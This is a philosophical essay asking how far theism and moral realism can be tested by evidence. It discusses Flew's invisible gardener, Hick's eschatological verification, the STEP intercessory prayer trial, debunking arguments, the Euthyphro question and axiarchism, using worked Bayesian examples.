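Flew's short 1950 paper *Theology & Falsification* tells a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One believes a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer concludes the gardener is also intangible and has no scent. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

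Flew thought that when a child is dying of throat cancer and God does nothing visible to help, believers often defend God's love by saying it is not like human love. He asked what would have to happen to show that God does not love us, or does not exist. He argued that a statement asserts nothing if it rules nothing out.

In one of two replies published alongside the paper in Flew, Hare and Mitchell's *Theology & Falsification* (1971), R. M. Hare imagines a lunatic who is convinced that all Oxford dons want to murder him, and who takes every friendly don as proof of their cunning. Hare agrees that this conviction asserts nothing, because nothing could count against it, but it makes a great difference to how the man lives. He thinks religious faith is similar, and expressivists say something close to this about moral judgement.

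Basil Mitchell answers that believers do let evidence count against their belief. In his story, a partisan in a wartime resistance movement spends a night talking to a stranger, who says he is secretly its leader and asks to be trusted whatever happens. Later the partisan sometimes sees him helping the resistance and sometimes in police uniform, handing over patriots. The partisan admits that this counts against the stranger but still trusts him.

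Suppose Mitchell's partisan starts with odds of 9:1 that the stranger is on his side, and that each apparent betrayal is three times as likely if the stranger isn't. After two betrayals the odds are even, and after three they are 1:3. So the partisan can reasonably keep trusting the stranger for a while, but not forever. He also gives thanks when the stranger helps him, and says "the Stranger knows best" when the stranger doesn't. That is inconsistent if he treats the help as evidence, because refusals must then count at least a little against the stranger.

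Law (2023) argues in *Antony Flew on Religious Language* that Flew confused a fault in how people defend a claim with a fault in the claim itself. Some creationists will never give up their belief that the universe is about 6,000 years old. They explain the order of the fossils by saying that Noah's flood buried sea creatures first and humans last, because humans were clever enough to escape the water longest. These creationists are still plainly asserting something, since their belief contradicts geology. Similarly, a moral realist who would never change her mind may still be making a claim, and it may even be true.

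### What would a moral realist see at the end of the road?

In *Theology and Verification*, Hick (1960) accepts that a factual claim has to make some difference to experience, but argues that the difference may come after death. In his example, two men travel along the same road, one thinking that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same things around each bend, but when they turn the last corner, it will be clear which of them was right.

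A claim can be verifiable without being falsifiable. If there is life after death, people will find out, but if there isn't, nobody will be around to find out. Hick takes this future experience to show only that believers and atheists really disagree, not to give anyone evidence now.

We can also ask a moral realist Flew's question about what would count against the belief. Derek Parfit's answer was lasting disagreement between ideal reasoners. But a robust realist who thinks people are bad at detecting moral facts can accept any pattern of agreement or disagreement. She and an error theorist could learn every non-moral fact about the universe and still disagree about whether cruelty is wrong independently of anyone's stance.

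Error theorists are in the same position, because no experience would show them to be right. By Hick's standard, neither side would be making a factual claim.

However, Hick meant his standard for matters of fact, and said that we do not speak of verifying logically necessary truths. Robust realists usually think fundamental moral truths are necessary, though few would call them truths of logic. Hick's own example of a claim that might be verified but never falsified was that three sevens in a row occur in the decimal expansion of π. That claim is necessary if true, and calculation has verified it within the first 2,000 digits. A robust realist can fairly ask us to compare her view with mathematics rather than with claims about gardeners. But people who calculate the digits of π get the same answer, whereas ethics has no agreed method of calculation.

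### Praying for heart patients

Some beliefs about God have consequences that doctors can check. In *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) randomly divided 1,802 patients awaiting heart bypass surgery at six American hospitals into three groups. Members of two Catholic groups and one Protestant group prayed for some of the patients for 14 days, starting the night before the operation. The people praying knew only each patient's first name and last initial, and they added a request for a quick recovery with no complications to their usual prayers. The staff who assessed the patients did not know which of the three study groups each patient was in.

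| What the patient heard | Did the groups pray? | Patients | Any complication within 30 days | Major event within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They might or might not pray | Yes | 604 | 52% | 18% |
| They might or might not pray | No | 597 | 51% | 13% |
| They would pray | Yes | 601 | 59% | 14% |

Among patients who did not know whether the groups were praying for them, prayer made no difference to the rate of complications. Patients who knew they were receiving prayers did worse. Doctors quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Largest Study of Prayer to Date Finds It Has No Power* speculated that the news may have made patients worry about how ill they were, but Benson and colleagues say this result may be due to chance, as may the extra major events in the first group. If the first group had had fewer major events instead, some believers would probably have called it an answer to prayer.

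The trial is strong evidence that the prayers had no large effect, but almost no evidence against a tiny one. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in complications from about 50% to 40%. On a rough calculation, the figures for the first two groups are well over a thousand times as probable if the prayers had no effect as if they had an effect of that size. But the figures are only about 1.2 times as probable if the prayers had no effect as if they lowered the rate by one percentage point.

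The study also tested only extra prayers from strangers. About 96% of the patients expected friends, relatives or members of their congregations to pray for them, and the researchers could not reasonably ask those people to stop. Benson and colleagues say the study cannot show whether God exists or answers prayers.

That is too modest if someone's idea of God implies that such prayers work. Suppose a woman gives God's existence a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if God exists, the prayers had a 0.8 chance of producing the large effect. The result should lower her confidence that God exists to about 0.17. If she had put that chance at 0.1, her confidence would fall only to about 0.47.

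Believers can say after the trial that God does not take part in experiments, but this is more convincing from someone who said it beforehand. David Myers's page *The Harvard Prayer Experiment* links to a statement he wrote in 1997 explaining why people of faith could predict that the trial would find no effect. He gave up the chance to count a positive result as strong support for his faith, so the negative result need not count heavily against it.

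### Suffering and order

A God who does not answer prayers might still have made the world, and the world might show signs of it. In 1989, the philosopher Paul Draper compared theism with what he called the hypothesis of indifference, that no benevolent or malevolent supernatural person is responsible for the condition of creatures on earth. Pain and pleasure mostly help animals survive and reproduce, as teeth and lungs do. But they also occur when they are no use, as when someone dying of cancer feels pain that no longer serves as a useful warning. Draper argued that this pattern is much more probable if the hypothesis of indifference is true than if a perfectly good God exists.

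This version of the problem of evil needs only a likelihood ratio. It therefore doesn't require proof that God could have no reason to permit suffering, and it avoids Flew's demand for something that would disprove God's love outright.

Richard Swinburne uses the same method to argue for God. He thinks a good God would have reason to make an orderly universe containing conscious creatures who can make important choices, and that such a universe would be much less probable without God. He counts suffering as a difficulty but thinks God might permit it so that people's choices have real consequences. If the order of the universe were four times as probable with God as without, and the pattern of suffering only a quarter as probable, the two would cancel out.

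The probabilities are very hard to estimate. Theists agree that God acts well, but as Brenner notes, they dispute almost everything about what a perfectly good being would do. Their predictions also depend on moral assumptions, since pointless suffering is evidence against a good God only if a good being would try to prevent it. Still, people can debate each probability separately. Baker-Hytch points out in *Debunking Arguments in Parallel* that modern versions of the fine-tuning argument involve estimating how likely a life-permitting universe would be if God existed, and how likely it would be if there were a single universe and no God.

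A robust realist cannot copy Swinburne, because moral facts as she conceives them have no aims and make nothing.

### Which versions can we test?

Renz and Bell's *In Defence of Natural Religion* describes traditional Christianity as theism plus further claims, such as that God became a man and promises eternal happiness to the faithful. It defends views that leave these claims out. Such views can be wrong in fewer ways, but observation can also support them in fewer ways. Moral realists face the same choice when they decide whether to add the claim that people can detect moral facts.

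| Claim | What we should expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| God often heals people when strangers pray for them | Those people recover better | Large, careful trials that find no difference |
| A good God made the world but rarely intervenes | An orderly world with little pointless suffering | A great deal of pointless suffering |
| A creator with unknown aims never intervenes | Little except that there is a world | Almost nothing |
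| Acting rightly is acting in ways that sustain cooperation, and people can recognise it | Moral judgements follow what sustains cooperation | Moral judgements that have little to do with cooperation |
| Moral facts are not natural facts, but people can detect them | Informed and impartial people tend to agree | Lasting disagreement between such people |
| Moral facts are not natural facts, and people may be unable to detect them | Nothing in particular | No observation |

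The naturalist realist in the fourth row and the believer in healing prayer both make predictions that could turn out to be false, but a successful prediction would do less to support the naturalist. If strangers' prayers had halved the rate of complications, atheists would have been astonished. Error theorists will not be surprised if moral judgements follow what sustains cooperation, so that finding would do little to show that the naturalist's view is better than theirs.

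The most testable kinds of theism are therefore more testable than any familiar kind of moral realism. Robust realism that doesn't claim we can detect moral truths is about as untestable as belief in a creator who never intervenes.

### Do both have to explain something?

Harman's objection that moral facts explain nothing we observe resembles a common objection to belief in God. In *Moral and theological realism*, Shafer-Landau (2007) describes four sceptical arguments that seem to work against both moral realism and theism, and looks closely at this one. He denies that it must succeed against both views or fail against both, and thinks the realist's possible weaknesses are quite different from the theist's.

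Believers usually describe God as the cause of something, such as the universe, a miracle or a change in their own lives. If we can explain all of these without God, they lose a reason for believing. But robust realists never said that wrongness caused anything, so they lose nothing when psychologists explain moral judgement without it.

Baras (2017), in *The Explanatory Challenge*, argues that Shafer-Landau's reply is implausible as it stands and that, once repaired, it protects theism just as well. If moral facts don't have to explain anything because nobody expects them to have effects, a believer in a God who never intervenes can say the same about God. The realist could restrict this exemption to facts about what people ought to do or believe, but she would need a reason that didn't assume such facts exist.

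Baras also argues that Enoch's appeal to what deliberation requires, so far as it is plausible, can be used to defend theism. For example, a believer might say that people cannot work wholeheartedly for justice without assuming that justice will finally win, and that only God could guarantee this. Enoch can fairly reply to this particular argument that many people work for justice without expecting it to win, whereas nobody can stop making decisions.

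According to Brenner, Baras thinks realists and theists should both reject or qualify the demand for explanation. If Baras is right, this removes an objection to each view without adding evidence for either.

### Religious experience and moral intuition

Many people believe in God because they seem to have experienced God's presence. Swinburne defends this with a "principle of credulity", on which things are probably as they seem unless there is some special reason for doubt. This closely resembles Huemer's principle about seemings. Someone who uses Huemer's principle to support the intuition that torture is wrong therefore has to accept that religious experience also provides some justification for belief in God, at least before considering reasons for doubt.

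One reason to doubt religious experiences is that they conflict. Some people seem to meet a personal God, some seem to meet one of many gods, and others feel that they are one with everything. Baker-Hytch thinks believers and moral realists can give the same answer to this kind of doubt. Suppose three people standing together consult their navigation devices, which place them in Bicester, Abingdon and Didcot. The devices are unreliable about the town, but all three place them in Oxfordshire. Perhaps religious experiences are likewise reliable only about something vague, such as the existence of a higher power, and moral intuitions only about very general principles.

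Baker-Hytch sees little difference between religion and morality here, but moral intuition seems to do better. Nearly everyone who considers torturing babies thinks it is wrong, and that judgment is much more specific than anything about religion that people of all faiths and none agree on. The advantage is smaller than it looks, since error theorists also expect people to agree about torture.

Religious belief is more open to independent checks than moral belief. If someone hears a voice naming the day the world will end, others can check that prediction, but the intuition that cruelty is wrong yields no such prediction. There are also arguments for God, such as the fine-tuning argument, that do not assume God exists. If one of them worked, and if God would probably want people to be aware of him, we would have a reason to trust religious experience. Baker-Hytch knows of no attempt to show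 that our moral faculties are reliable using only non-moral premises.

### Explaining religious belief away

Psychologists have proposed that people are quick to see signs of agents because this kept their ancestors alive. Mistaking the wind in the grass for a lion wastes a little energy, but mistaking a lion for the wind may be fatal. The same habit might lead people to see an agent behind storms, illnesses and the order of nature. According to Kwan (2023), in *Comparative Assessment of Theistic & Naturalistic Explanations of Religious Belief*, the philosopher Robert Nola argues from naturalistic explanations of religious belief to the conclusion that God does not exist. Most debunkers of religion claim only that these explanations leave the beliefs without support.

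If God made the universe, people would not have believed in God without God, because there would have been no people. Joshua Thurow thinks we should ignore this fact, and gives the example of Jones, who believes there is beer in his fridge because he wants some. There is beer, and it happens to be holding down a button that would destroy Jones if released. Without the beer, Jones would not exist to believe in it, but he still has no good reason for his belief.

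Baker-Hytch replies that the beer did nothing to shape Jones's wishful thinking, whereas God, if he exists, is the ultimate cause of human minds. He accepts that this causal link is not enough by itself. Dorothy, for example, believes in the Big Bang because she read about it in a medieval fantasy whose author made it up. The Big Bang is the ultimate cause of the book, but the book gives her no knowledge of it. Baker-Hytch thinks religious belief is different because the mechanisms behind it respond to persons and order, which theists regard as traces of God. He admits that this makes it very hard to say what people would have believed without God.

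We can avoid the difficulty by assuming an orderly world with people in it and comparing how probable religious belief would be with and without God. If the psychologists are right, it would be very probable either way. The order itself may be evidence for God, but someone persuaded by Swinburne has already counted it, and people's tendency to notice it is no reason to count it again.

Another objection is that a habit of seeing agents everywhere is known to produce mistakes, including belief in ghosts. Matthew Braddock adds that the mechanisms behind religious belief have mostly produced belief in many gods or limited ones, which monotheists themselves think is false. Hans van Eyghen replies that monotheists can treat much of this as a confused awareness of real beings such as angels, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that angels exist. Baker-Hytch has a better reply. He argues that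 the mechanisms are only one cause of religious belief among many, so a process that goes wrong with some cultural influences may be reliable with others. But we would need a way to tell which influences help.

He concludes that belief in God is slightly safer from debunking than belief in robust moral facts, mainly because God could have caused people to believe in him. In this comparison, he sets aside the possibility that God also gave people moral knowledge.

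### Which reasons for atheism carry over?

A 2009 survey of philosophers found that a majority favoured moral realism but only about 15% favoured theism. Baker-Hytch calculates that even if nearly all the theists were realists, around 40% of the philosophers accepted moral realism without believing in God. Whether this combination is reasonable depends on why they rejected God.

Some atheists reason that we can explain why people believe in God without supposing that he exists, that nothing else we observe requires him, and that believers weaken their claims whenever a prediction fails. These reasons apply at least as well to robust realism. The moral facts it posits cause nothing, so they could not have produced anyone's belief in them, whereas God might have produced belief in himself. An atheist who relies on these reasons and remains a robust realist needs something to weigh against them,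 such as Enoch's argument or great confidence in her intuitions.

People often lose their faith in God, but hardly anyone comes to doubt that torturing babies is wrong. This difference supports moral realism less than it may seem to, because constructivists can keep that moral conviction without being realists, whereas atheists have no similar way to keep God.

Other atheists are moved mainly by suffering or by unanswered prayers. These are reasons to think that a good God who intervenes does not exist, and they have no counterpart in ethics. If the pattern of suffering is four times as probable without God, someone who gave God and robust realism a probability of 0.5 each should lower her probability for God to 0.2 and can leave realism at 0.5. She should not count this as a success for realism, because nothing she could have observed would have raised her confidence in moral facts that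 cause nothing and that nobody can detect. Her confidence in God would have risen if she had observed almost no pointless suffering.

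## Would evidence for God support moral realism?

Most believers think that God's existence and moral facts are connected. If God is perfectly good, there must be such a thing as goodness, so evidence for God seems to be evidence for moral realism too. Someone who treats the two as separate questions can change her mind about one without changing it about the other.

God is supposed to have a mind, so if stealing is wrong only because God forbids it, its wrongness depends on God's stance. Evidence for such a God would count against stance-independent moral truth.

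### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Philosophers now ask the same question about God and morality. Crummett and Swenson's *God and moral knowledge* uses the example of keeping promises. If keeping promises is right because God wants people to do it, it would be circular to say that God wants this because it is right. But if God has no reason for wanting it, morality looks arbitrary.

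| What makes fundamental moral claims true | Are they stance-independent? | Effect of evidence for such a God on realism |
|---|---|---|
| God's will or commands | No | Counts against it |
| God's nature, for example if being good is resembling God | Disputed | Unclear |
| Nothing about God, who simply knows them | Yes | Counts for it |

The second view is hard to classify because God's nature presumably includes love, which is an attitude. Robert Adams thinks excellence is a kind of likeness to God, and he wants that likeness to hold whatever anyone thinks about it. Brenner's definition of realism requires only that moral truths not depend on human attitudes, so even the first view can count as realism.

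A believer can also accept that God's commands create duties without giving up stance-independence. In *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*, Cutter compares these commands to the laws of a legitimate government. Driving on the left may be wrong only because the law forbids it, but the duty to obey legitimate authorities does not come from the law. If that duty is fundamental and stance-independent, realism is true even though many particular duties depend on God's commands.

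The same evidence for God can therefore make one person more confident in moral realism and another less confident. Suppose both give God a probability of 0.2, and both give realism a probability of 0.5 if there is no God. One thinks that God, if real, probably did not invent morality, so she gives realism 0.7 if God exists. The other thinks that if God exists, God's will is probably what makes moral claims true, so he gives realism 0.2 in that case. If the evidence raises both people's probability for God to 0.6, her probability for realism rises from 0.54 to 0.62, while his falls from 0.44 to 0.32.

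### Does God's goodness explain anything?

Sturgeon claims that Hitler's depravity explains his crimes, but Hitler's beliefs and desires seem to explain them just as well. Brenner argues that God's goodness is harder to leave out of an explanation. If Hitler lacked empathy, events in his life can presumably explain why, and calling him depraved adds nothing. But nothing happened to God that could explain God's desires.

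Suppose God made a beautiful universe and creatures like us. If God is perfectly good, and beauty and creatures like us are good, then God's goodness explains why God wanted to make both. A believer who leaves out goodness has to accept two unexplained desires. Adding moral facts therefore makes the explanation simpler in this case.

Brenner's proposal also answers the objection that moral facts have no effects. God knows what is good and acts on it, so what is good affects what happens. This works even if goodness is not a natural property, since believers already accept that something outside nature can affect nature.

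However, the explanation depends on how one answers Socrates' question. If "good" just means "what God wants", then saying that God made the universe because it was good only means that God made it because God wanted to. Goodness can't explain God's choices if it is just whatever God wills.

Someone who believed in a creator but not in moral facts could offer a rival explanation, that God loves conscious creatures and wants them to have beautiful things to enjoy. This single desire would also explain both facts. Brenner can ask why God has that desire rather than some other. For a good God, Swinburne answers that a being who knows everything and is perfectly free will know what is good and have nothing to stop it from acting accordingly. But this assumes that knowing something is good is enough to motivate even God, which followers of Hume would deny.

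Brenner admits that his argument will appeal only to people who already believe in God, and that these people will already be moral realists. He thinks the argument can still reassure them about Harman's challenge.

### Would moral knowledge without God be luck?

Crummett and Swenson argue in the other direction, from moral knowledge to God. They compare moral beliefs to a clock. A stopped clock may happen to show the right time, but nobody can learn the time from it. If a clock agrees with our watch, the best explanation is usually that someone set it and it works.

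Some philosophers think that if there is nothing beyond the natural world, our moral faculties could be right only by luck, because evolution could easily have given us other values. If God exists, however, God would know the moral truth, could arrange for evolution to produce creatures who knew it too, and might well want to.

An atheist can reply that she is more confident that she has moral knowledge than she is in any argument that she couldn't have it. Crummett and Swenson accept that this may be rational, but her having moral knowledge would then be a lucky accident, whereas a believer can explain why people have it. McKay (2023), in *Moral knowledge and the existence of god*, similarly argues that if people can reach largely accurate and complete moral knowledge, God's existence is more probable than naturalism, other things being equal.

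The clock comparison leaves out an important difference. We know the clock is right because we checked it against a watch, but, as with Street's dilemma, nobody has observed that our moral beliefs are right.

Suppose a realist gives God's existence a probability of 0.2, and thinks that people would have reliable moral beliefs with probability 0.8 if God exists and 0.2 if not. If she is certain that people's moral beliefs are reliable, she should raise her probability for God's existence to 0.5. An error theorist does not have this evidence. The realist should not then cite God as a new reason to trust her moral beliefs, because she raised her probability for God's existence by trusting them.

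Independent evidence for God would be more useful to her. Suppose she starts out unsure whether people's moral beliefs are reliable. If she thinks the probability that God exists is 0.2, the probability that those beliefs are reliable is 0.32. If the fine-tuning of the universe raised the probability of God to 0.6, the probability of reliability would rise to 0.56. This may be the best way for evidence about God to help realism, because it would make it more credible that people can detect moral facts, and their intuitions would then be better evidence.

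But if God would want people to know right from wrong, their moral ignorance is evidence against God's existence. Elbert argues in *God and the Problem of Blameless Moral Ignorance* that a good and all-powerful God would give every rational agent enough moral knowledge to act morally, and that many people have lacked it through no fault of their own. Cutter quotes Peter van Inwagen, himself a Christian, as saying that typical human beings see nothing wrong with genocide.

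Crummett and Swenson claim only that God ensured some degree of agreement between our intuitions and the truth. This fits history better than a stronger claim would, but it weakens their argument, because the less accurate our moral beliefs are, the less luck an atheist needs to explain them.

### How does God know?

If God made our moral beliefs match the moral truths, we can ask how God knew those truths. Baras (2017), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, applies to God the challenge Hartry Field raised about mathematicians, which is to explain why their beliefs match the facts. God's moral beliefs are supposed to agree perfectly with the moral truths. If those truths do not depend on God and cause nothing, this agreement seems just as hard to explain as the accuracy of our own moral beliefs.

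Crummett and Swenson answer that God could not have been mistaken, because being right about everything is part of what God is. In the same way, a man called Bob could not have been a tree. Baras replies that we would still have to explain why such a being exists. Saying that it exists necessarily may not help, because even necessary truths can need explaining. For example, if we knew only that every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes, we would suspect that the pattern either breaks down later or has an explanation.

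In *The uncanny accuracy of God's mathematical beliefs*, Knowles (2019) argues that a general account of divine knowledge can explain why God is right about mathematics, and therefore why we are. Cutter suggests that God directly perceives moral truths. Baras concedes that this would solve the problem if moral truths can affect God, but he finds it counterintuitive that they could affect anything. Most robust realists would agree. They could say instead that moral truths explain God's beliefs non-causally, but then they would need to say why moral truths couldn't explain human beliefs in the same way, without God.

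If God's will makes moral claims true, God's moral knowledge is easy to explain, because God only has to know what God wants. But the truths God knows are then not stance-independent, so this explanation doesn't help a realist.

### Why would God want people to know?

The obvious answer is that a perfectly good God would want people to be good, which requires moral knowledge. Morton points out in *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?* that this answer assumes moral claims, even though the evolutionary argument puts our knowledge of such claims in doubt. If believers may assume a moral truth here, atheists may do the same, as Enoch did when he assumed that survival is good.

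Morton tries to avoid that assumption by appealing to God's attitudes. Realists can accept that some reasons depend on attitudes, and if God loves people, God has a reason to do what benefits them. Morton argues that people are happier the more they resemble God, and that moral knowledge makes them more like God whatever the moral truths are, because God knows all those truths. Alternatively, God may want to be glorified, and creatures who resemble God may glorify God best.

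Neither story requires us to know beforehand which acts are right. But both add claims about what God wants and what would satisfy God, and each added claim makes the hypothesis less probable. The predictions are also uncertain. A God who wanted glory might prefer people to believe, falsely, that worship was their highest duty, and a loving God might give them false beliefs that made them happier. Morton's argument is better as a defence for people who already hold the relevant beliefs about God than as evidence for those beliefs.

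### A world that exists because it is good

Cutter thinks realists have reason to accept some form of axiarchism, the view that the natural world exists and has certain basic features because it is good that it does. Belief in a good creator is one form. But John Leslie and Derek Parfit suggested that the world might exist because it is good, even if no one made it for that reason, and Thomas Nagel has proposed that some laws of nature are directed towards valuable outcomes. If some form of axiarchism is true, people may have reliable moral beliefs because it is good that they do.

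If value helped explain why there is anything to observe, that would directly answer Harman. And if this explanation involved no divine mind, there would be no need to explain how God came to know the moral truths.

A universe directed towards the good could make moral knowledge more than a coincidence, but it might still not explain how moral truths influence anyone's beliefs. Cutter illustrates the difference with someone who guesses the combination to a vault and reads the secret documents inside. The documents explain her beliefs about them, but she got in by coincidence. Defenders of a universe directed towards the good would still have to explain how people come into contact with moral truths, perhaps by saying that people can perceive them with the intellect.

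Cutter thinks axiarchism could also explain why the universe permits life, why its laws are simple and why there is consciousness. An error theorist could reply that the universe may be directed towards conscious life without conscious life being good. Cutter argues that goodness is a much less arbitrary foundation for reality than spaghetti. That comparison seems right, but it is less clear that goodness is less arbitrary than consciousness. Pointless suffering is also a problem for axiarchism, as it is for belief in a good God.

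Cutter doubts that probabilities help much in deciding how lucky we would be to have true moral beliefs if the universe were not directed towards the good. Evolution led parents to believe that they should care for their children. It is conceivable that parents should instead surround their children with a circle of leaves, but it is hard to say how probable that was before we had any evidence or intuitions. If there is no good answer, estimates of how strongly moral knowledge supports God's existence are also doubtful.

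### A message in the stars

*Could we find evidence for moral realism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines seeing "KANT IS RIGHT ABOUT EVERYTHING" spelled out in the stars of a distant galaxy. The essay adapts an example from the philosopher Philip Goff, in which physicists find the text of the Quran in the first state of the universe. It concludes that the message would make Kant's ethics more likely to be true.

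The message would certainly not be an accident. Even a random string of 30 letters and spaces would match it only about once in 10<sup>43</sup> tries, and stars do not usually form letters. Light from even the nearest large galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to reach us, so the stars would have been in position long before Kant or the English language existed. Once astronomers had ruled out a hoax, they would have to conclude that someone had foreseen both Kant and English, or could alter the light on its way here.

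This would be overwhelming evidence of a powerful being, but a commenter on the essay objects that it would show only what that being believes. Even that assumes the being is sincere, and not joking or testing how easily people defer to authority. The essay's author replies that a being with so much power and knowledge is more likely than we are to be right. But the ability to arrange stars is not obviously a sign of the ability to detect moral truths. Kant also thought that most of the planets were inhabited, so we would already have some reason to doubt the being's judgement about "everything".

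Suppose a reader gives Kant's ethics a probability of 0.1 and is sure that the message is sincere. An author who can detect moral truths will endorse Kant's ethics only if it is true, while an author who can't has a 0.1 chance of endorsing it whether or not it is true.

| Chance that the author can detect moral truths | Likelihood ratio for Kant's ethics | New probability of Kant's ethics |
|---|---|---|
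| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 0.91 |

So the reader's conclusion depends almost entirely on information that isn't in the message. The author could help by adding an argument for Kant's ethics that the reader could assess for herself.

Moral realism could be false even if Kant was right. If Kantian constructivists have understood him correctly, a reliable message that he was right would be evidence against stance-independence. A message saying that cruelty would be wrong whatever any mind thought, including the mind of the message's author, would be better evidence for realism.

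If God wrote the message, and God's will makes acts right, God's endorsement would be enough to make Kant's rules binding, so nobody would need to ask whether God could detect moral truths. The message would be excellent evidence about how people ought to behave, but the rules would depend on God's stance.
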